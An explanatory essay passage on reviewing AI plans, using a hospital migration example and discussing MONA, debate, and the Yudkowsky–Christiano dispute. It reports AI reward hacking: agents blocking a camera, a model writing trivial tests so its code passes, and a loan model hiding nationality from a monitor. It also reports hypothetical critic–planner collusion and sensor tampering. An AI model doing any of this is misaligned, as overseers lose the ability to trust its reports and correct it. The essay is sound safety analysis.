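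The models in these experiments are now old, and a wrong click or a dead end had only minor consequences. The results support letting an agent revise its plan when mistakes do little harm, but they don't show how many harmful mistakes feedback would catch in time.

### What a trial can miss

Some harm appears only after the trial seems to be over. Suppose the new system drops repeat prescriptions when they come up for renewal after six weeks. If the hospital moves one ward a week, about six more wards will have moved before anyone on ward 6 notices. Pausing between wards helps only if the pause is longer than the delay, and the hospital may not know how long the delay is. Staff could check for a fault like this one by setting the clock forward on a test copy of the system.

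A trial can also be too small. Suppose the new server can process 1,000 entries an hour and each ward sends 45. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time in hours to save an entry is 1 / (1,000 − entries sent per hour).

| Wards moved | Entries per hour | Average time to save one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 3.8 seconds |
| 4 | 180 | 4.4 seconds |
| 12 | 540 | 7.8 seconds |
| 20 | 900 | 36 seconds |

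Even after twelve wards had moved, staff would have little warning of the coming delay. The hospital could find the delay in advance by replaying a busy day's entries from all twenty wards into a test copy, but someone would first have to suspect that the load matters.

A good trial result also says little about a system that behaves well only while people are testing it.

The planner may also be able to influence what people observe. If it chooses the trial ward, it can pick the quietest one, and if it writes the comparison program, it can leave out the laboratory results. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of interference in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. An agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. The agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both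 boxes into the hole. The hospital's best protection is to have someone other than the planner choose the ward and the measurements.

### When results become rewards

The results of carrying out a plan can inform people, but developers can also use them as rewards in training. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can lead to reward hacking, in which a system learns a strategy that produces excellent measured results but that nobody would want if they understood it. They are mainly concerned with multi-step reward hacking, where the strategy works only if the system takes at least two steps together.

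Suppose a developer trains a planning system on thousands of simulated migrations and rewards it for speed and for few reported errors. It could learn to introduce an error form so tedious that nobody fills it in, then rush the transfer. The form doesn't speed up the migration, but it prevents the many reports that rushing would otherwise produce, so the two steps together earn a high reward. A supervisor may see nothing wrong with either step.

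In ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, step *i* gets credit for everything that follows:

*r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*ₜ

Here *r* is the reward at each step and *t* is the last step. (Developers often give later rewards less weight.) In MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the step gets credit only for

*r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is the supervisor's estimate of how much the step will help later on, made without seeing what it leads to. The tedious form then earns only what the supervisor thinks of it when the system proposes it. The low error count a month later adds nothing. The supervisor doesn't have to spot the trick, because a supervisor who sees no benefit in a tedious form has no reason to rate it above a simple one.

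Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to set up later rewards. It still has an incentive to talk the supervisor into approving the current step.

MONA was tested in two settings with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model, and also in Camera Dropbox. In the first setting, the model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as a set in which every test had the same answer. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. With MONA, the measured score was lower and the programs were better.

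In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to decide on the loan. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training almost never triggered the monitor, yet scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply, while the model trained with MONA was unaffected.

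How the supervisor formed the estimate mattered. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten application. The hidden signal came back because the model in training learned to influence the copy's decisions. Rewarding a step for its simulated results can therefore bring back much of the original problem.

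MONA doesn't stop hacks that need only one step, such as a program that stores the expected answers to the tests, and it gives up good strategies that the supervisor can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts during the game but turned out to be brilliant. In 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. Their language-model tasks had only two steps each, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

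Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed from the original data that agents with ordinary training hacked in 91.5% of runs, while agents trained with MONA never did. Heath then replaced the MONA agents' perfect supervisor with one that had learned from examples. The best resulting agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect supervisor. Heath used at most about 3,000 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. The pilot therefore doesn't show whether a realistic supervisor would be good enough.

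MONA limits what the system is rewarded for, but not what it can observe, so a planner trained this way can still learn on Sunday that a blood result is missing and revise the plan for ward 7. But the hospital could accidentally lose MONA's benefit by trying a hundred planning systems on one ward each and keeping the one with the fewest reported errors. That would select for tedious forms, much as ordinary training does.

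### Trying out an argument

People can test arguments too. Programmers run their code, and mathematicians try a claim on examples before trusting a proof of it. A single counterexample refuted Walter's claim about finite groups.

These tests can mislead in the same way as a small trial. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every *n* from 0 to 39, but for *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A counterexample shows that a conclusion is false, but not which step of its proof is wrong.

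For some claims, such as Alice's about the factors of RSA-2048, testing examples is no easier than the original problem.

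## Is plan review a harder obfuscated-arguments problem or a different one?

The hospital can't test erasing its disks, so its reviewers have to rely on an argument that nothing will be lost. A dishonest planner could obfuscate that argument like any other. Plan review may just be the obfuscated-arguments problem with longer arguments and worse odds for the reviewers. Or plans may go wrong in ways that no search for a bad step would reveal.

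### Turning a plan into an argument

Anyone who recommends a plan is claiming that it will turn out well. An argument for that claim needs four kinds of premise:

- **The starting state.** The copy made at eight o'clock holds 200,000 entries.
- **The effect of each step.** Step 3 moves every entry made since the copy.
- **What stays unchanged.** Nothing adds entries to the old system after it closes.
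- **The value of the end state.** Having the records in the new system is worth a night of working on paper.

If the premises are complete enough to make the argument valid, a bad plan must have at least one false premise, and reviewers can look for it by checking the argument in parts. For example, the laboratory machine makes the premise about the old system false. A migration that saves every entry but leaves the nurses too exhausted to work safely on Sunday has a false premise about the value of the end state.

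The planner may know that the plan is bad without knowing which premise is false. Suppose the plan gives each of the 20 wards 10 pads of paper forms, for a total of 200, and the hospital used 230 pads in a similar outage last year. At least one ward will probably run out. But last year's records give only the total, and 10 pads look like plenty for almost any ward the judge picks. Bob can't say which ward will run short, but he can still win this debate because the judge can check the sum, much as a primality test shows that RSA-2048 is composite without finding its factors.

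Bob is worse off if he knows from experience that the plan is bad. Barnes and Christiano assume that there are broadly two ways of knowing things, reasoning step by step and learning patterns from data, and that debate mainly checks the reasoning. An AI system that has seen ten thousand migrations might correctly recognise this one as the kind that fails, but it could not name the false premise if Alice asked.

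Plans have one advantage over arguments, which is that people can often repair a plan without finding the flaw. If the hospital keeps 40 spare pads in a central store, it has enough for whichever ward runs out. A mathematician who knows that one of a thousand lemmas is false can't repair the proof by adding spare lemmas.

### Plans that need every step

Plan review is arguably a harder version of the obfuscated-arguments problem because many plans need every step to work. This gives them poor stability, meaning that wrong verdicts on some steps can easily change the verdict on the whole plan.

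Suppose a plan has 1,024 steps that must all succeed, and Alice repeatedly splits it in half for ten levels. Both halves must hold at every split, so ρ is 2 by Li and colleagues' definition. This factor multiplies at each level, reaching 2¹⁰, or 1,024, even though a ρ of 2 looks very stable. Splitting the plan into 32 groups of 32 doesn't help, because 32² is also 1,024.

Debating can take more work than reading the whole plan. Suppose a 1,024-step plan has one bad step. If Bob doesn't know where it is, each debate ends at a step chosen at random. He has a 63% chance of reaching the bad step within 1,024 debates, and he needs about 3,070 for a 95% chance.

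A long proof has the same structure, but Lean can check every step with little computation. If a person spent fifteen minutes checking each step of the hospital's plan, 1,024 steps would take 256 hours, and many of the person's judgments would still be forecasts.

Li and colleagues' lower bound doesn't account for what a reviewer may know about where errors are likely, and hospitals have records of what usually goes wrong. If half of failed migrations failed at one of the same 20 steps, checking those 20 would catch half the failures for 2% of the work. The records are less useful against a dishonest planner, who can read them too and put the flaw somewhere else.

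Spare capacity makes a plan more stable. Suppose the wards need ten extra nurses on the night. If the hospital rosters exactly ten, one absence spoils the plan and ρ is 10. If it rosters twelve, the plan fails only when at least three are absent, so ρ is 12/3, or 4. If it rosters twenty, the plan fails only when at least eleven are absent, so ρ is 20/11, or about 1.8.

These spares work because any nurse can replace any other. If ten steps must all work and each has its own backup, ρ is still 10, because the definition allows for a step and its backup failing together. If the steps and backups each have an independent 2% chance of failing, the backups cut the plan's chance of failure from 18% to 0.4%. But if each backup uses the same network as the step it protects and fails whenever that step fails, the chance stays at 18%. A reviewer of a plan with many backups should ask what the backups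 share, which may not be mentioned in any of the steps.

A fragile plan can also have a stable argument in its favour. Suppose 99 hospitals have already carried out these 1,024 steps, 95 of them report that they lost nothing, and the judge will approve the plan if at least 90 did. Six of the 95 reports would have to be false to change the verdict, so ρ is about 16 instead of 1,024. But this argument assumes that this hospital is like the others. If it has a laboratory machine that writes straight to the old database and none of the others did, the plan could fail here even if all 95 reports are true. A plan that nobody has tried has no record to support this kind of argument.

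### Bad plans made of good steps

All of this assumes that a bad plan contains a false premise that someone can find. If reviewers judge only the individual steps, there may be no false premise, as with the hospital's swapped plan, so they also have to look at how the steps combine.

A plan with 100 steps has 4,950 pairs of steps and 161,700 triples. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need about two working weeks for the pairs and more than a year for the triples. Most of these combinations are harmless because the steps have nothing to do with each other. If the plan fell into ten groups of ten steps, and steps in different groups never involved the same people, equipment or records, the reviewer would have only 450 pairs and 1,200 triples to check. But somebody has to know what each step involves to group them correctly, and the hospital's planners would probably have put the laboratory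 and the old disks in different groups.

Some robot planning systems now check steps in combination as well as individually. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a system that divides an instruction into chunks and keeps each chunk only if it has a legitimate purpose and no harmful outcome. A verification agent then looks for hazards that arise when acceptable chunks are combined. For example, a robot can safely pour either bleach or an ammonia cleaner into a bucket, but not both.

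The planner in this system has to explain how its plan avoids each harm, but the judge never sees the explanation, so a persuasive excuse can't make up for a dangerous plan. Debate lets the judge hear the planner's reasons because an opponent can attack them. Withholding the reasons makes sense when there is no opponent, but it also hides useful ones, such as why the old system must close before the transfer.

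*PlanGuard* (2026) has three AI judges independently rate a robot's complete plan alongside an image of its surroundings. They look for risks within and between subtasks, risks from the surroundings, and delayed harm. The judges also receive a safety precaution generated when the task was created, so they are less likely to miss a risk. A hospital's reviewers would have no such hint unless somebody had already thought of the danger. The plan must also be short enough for a judge to take in as a whole.

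Interactions between a plan's steps can be treated as extra premises, which is a reason to think that plan review is the same problem. If the argument needs "nothing writes to the old system after midnight", Alice can add that premise and split it up by account: the first account writes nothing, the second account writes nothing, and so on. But the split also needs the premise that the list of accounts is complete, and Alice has to rely on somebody's search to have found them all. When she claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below some number, she can divide the smaller numbers into ranges, and arithmetic guarantees that the ranges leave nothing out.

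Many arguments share this weakness. A review of research on caffeine is reliable only if it hasn't missed an important study, and a physics argument about an iceberg holds only if nothing outside the description is pushing on it. The difficulty therefore comes from reasoning about an open-ended world, which nearly all plans and some arguments require.

### Harm that the planner doesn't know about

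Barnes and Christiano set out to build a method that lets people learn anything a model knows. They focus on harm from misalignment, not incompetence. In the case they worry about, the model knows the consequences of a dangerous action and knows that people won't like them. If supervisors could learn everything the model knows, they could foresee those consequences too and train the model not to choose such actions.

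An honest planner that has never heard of the laboratory machine has nothing to reveal. Even with a complete solution to the obfuscated-arguments problem, the hospital could still approve that plan and lose 45 blood results, because it lacks a fact about its own equipment.

The boundary is less clear than this suggests. A language model has probably read that laboratory machines often write directly to a hospital's database, but it may not connect this with the disks unless someone asks what else writes to the old system. A good question can then reveal the danger, even though the planner wasn't hiding it.

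The table sorts harmful plans by whether the planner knows of the harm, whether the harm lies in a single step, and whether anyone could find it beforehand with reasonable effort.

| Planner knows? | Where the harm lies | Can anyone locate it? | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | One step | Yes | A step sends records to an outside address | Debate about the step |
| Yes | One step | No | Some ward will run out of forms | An argument from the total, or spare forms |
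| Yes | A combination | Yes | The transfer comes before the closing | Debate about the whole plan |
| Yes | A combination | No | Plans like this usually fail, but nobody can say why | Comparison with past plans |
| No | One step | Yes | The transfer program cuts off long notes | A test on old records |
| No | One step | No | One of the old disks will fail during copying | A second copy of every disk |
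| No | A combination | Yes | The laboratory machine writes after the transfer | Following a record through the plan |
| No | A combination | No | Two faults do harm only once every ward has moved | Moving slowly and keeping the old system |

The obfuscated-arguments problem concerns harm that the planner knows about but nobody can locate. Debate works best when an opponent can locate the harm. If the planner doesn't know about the harm, an opponent trained on the same data may not know about it either.

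A reviewer usually can't tell whether a planner left out the laboratory machine deliberately or never thought of it. Either planner would submit the same five steps and could say afterwards that it had overlooked the machine. The hospital therefore can't choose its review method based on whether the planner is dishonest or ignorant. Following a blood result through the plan would expose the omission in both cases.

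### Can people judge the plans that matter most?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that people can't inspect the output of a very capable AI system and determine whether its consequences will be good. He was thinking of plans powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI system. He argued that such a plan would rely on facts about the world that people don't know. If people could work out all its effects beforehand, the system that wrote it would have to be much weaker than people in that field.

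He compares this with showing an air conditioner's design to people in the thirteenth century. They could look at every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the design uses laws of physics they hadn't discovered. Similarly, a judge can't assess a premise in the argument for a plan if it belongs to a science the judge has never heard of.

The example may prove less than he intends, because someone could teach the missing physics in small pieces. Air in a cylinder gets warm when a piston compresses it. If the compressed air cools to room temperature and then expands, it becomes colder than the room. A thirteenth-century judge could feel both effects by hand. Amplification and debate depend on explanations like this, and nobody knows whether they exist for the most advanced plans. The judge here would also learn from an experiment, which a debate alone doesn't provide.

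Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, has asked what could give people even 50% confidence that a plan of this kind would go well. He considers three possible grounds: reviewing the plan, understanding how the system thinks, and having run the system on many similar tasks. He is pessimistic about all three, but least pessimistic about understanding how the system thinks.

Soares gives two reasons why reviewing the plan would fail. First, people couldn't evaluate it. He imagines a long string of instructions describing DNA for a protein factory that is supposed to build tiny machines. It would be very hard to confirm that the instructions do this and nothing else. Second, a real plan branches. A system might propose to build a laboratory, run experiments and then decide what to make. Because it hasn't chosen the later steps, anyone who approves the plan has to trust the system's thinking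 and its idea of a good result.

This second reason also applies to much more ordinary plans. A hospital that approves "move one ward, then revise the plan" is trusting whoever revises it. But the hospital can ask to approve each revision before anyone acts on it, so the argument is strongest when later decisions come too fast for review or when an early step can't be undone.

A reader of Soares's post was more hopeful. The reader argued that people will sometimes be wrongly confident that they could recognise a bad plan, but they can probably identify some kinds of plan that would be hard to fool them with, and accept only those. The hospital could do this by rejecting any plan with a step that it can neither test nor reverse.

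Christiano illustrates the drawback of such a policy with an AI system that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can build it and see whether it works, or turn it down. If they always turn such designs down, they permanently give up a large range of things that AI could do.

### Does splitting work outside mathematics?

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, has said he would be much more optimistic about splitting problems in mathematics than in anything involving the real world. He accepts that some practical work splits well. On a production line, each worker can do one task without understanding the rest, and in a competitive market, a firm can buy interchangeable parts from many suppliers. But he objects that supervisors would have to split nearly every problem and its subproblems well. One subproblem that people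 can't split without missing something important could ruin the result.

Another commenter replied that companies clearly achieve things no individual could, often by giving different people different parts of the work. Wentworth answered that this shows some problems split well, which he had never denied. In a 2018 experiment, people worked on programming problems in relay, each spending ten minutes before passing the code to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. They solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. The experiment was exploratory, and ten minutes is a short time to understand a stranger's code, so it only mildly supports Wentworth's view.

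The computer engineer Wei Dai questioned whether evidence from human organisations carries over to AI systems. He argued that much of the trouble in organisations comes from people having different interests, which copies of one AI system might not have, and that these copies could also supply almost unlimited free labour. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

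The hospital's experience partly supports each of them. The four department reviewers all wanted the records to be safe, yet together they approved a plan that lost some, so sharing a goal wasn't enough. But with enough cheap labour, the hospital could have followed every kind of record through the plan instead of asking four people one question each. That would have found the laboratory results, because blood results are a kind of record the hospital knew it had. A danger that belonged to no known category would be harder to find, however many copies were looking.

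### A supervisor as capable as the planner

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano replies that Yudkowsky is overconfident, and probably wrong, in claiming that people can't verify such plans. He says that in virtually every field of research and development, verifying an idea is much easier than coming up with it.

This is true of most engineering, but engineers usually verify an invention by building and testing it. They have much less experience verifying one that they can't test and can use only once. Littman and colleagues' results on planning don't settle the matter either, because checking a plan can be very hard even when finding it is harder.

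Christiano also concedes that some harm would escape human reviewers. An AI system might tamper with the sensors people rely on in a way they couldn't recognise, even after studying the proposed actions for a very long time. Other bad actions might have no effects that people could understand for years, and by then the world might be too complex for them to judge the result.

His hopes therefore don't depend on people reviewing plans unaided. In a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture in December 2022, he described one simple design in which a single model both proposes plans and answers people's questions about what those plans would do. People use the answers to decide how much reward each plan gets. Both parts of the model learn from the same experience, and the goal is for the answers to be at least as accurate as the planner's implicit beliefs.

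Alfour worried that the planner might suddenly learn to plan years ahead while the supervisor was still good only at judging day-long plans, and that people would then approve a disastrous plan. Christiano asked what could improve the planner without also improving the supervisor. Alfour suggested that the planner might search the internet for techniques and try them until one worked. Christiano replied that the supervisor would see the results of those trials too.

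His answer about knowledge is good, since the two parts share everything they learn. Incentives are a more serious problem. Barnes and Christiano had noted two years earlier that when nobody can check the true answer, training is likely to reward answers that sound plausible to people. A supervisor could then know what a plan would do and still report something else.

Using a second AI system as a critic is meant to help with this, but Yudkowsky doubts the critic would keep opposing the planner. If its goals differed from both the planner's and people's, an advanced enough critic might approve a dangerous design in return for a share of what the planner gains. Christiano thinks this puts too much weight on the systems' goals, because developers can keep searching in training until they find a system that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals. That would make collusion harder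 in training, but a critic could still behave differently when the stakes were real and nobody could check its verdict.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had disagreed in a similar way about amplification. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky wrote that he could not see a concrete version of the scheme in which all the parts worked at once, and he considered the obstacles severe. Christiano replied that the obstacles were all legitimate difficulties and that he largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them.

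Alfour also raised the problem that an AI system can use tools and keep notes, so its planning may happen partly outside the model. He and Christiano agreed that, in principle, a model with only pencil and paper could become part of a system that deliberately disempowers everyone, even though nothing inside the model represents that fact. A supervisor could then know everything the model knew and still be unaware of the harm.
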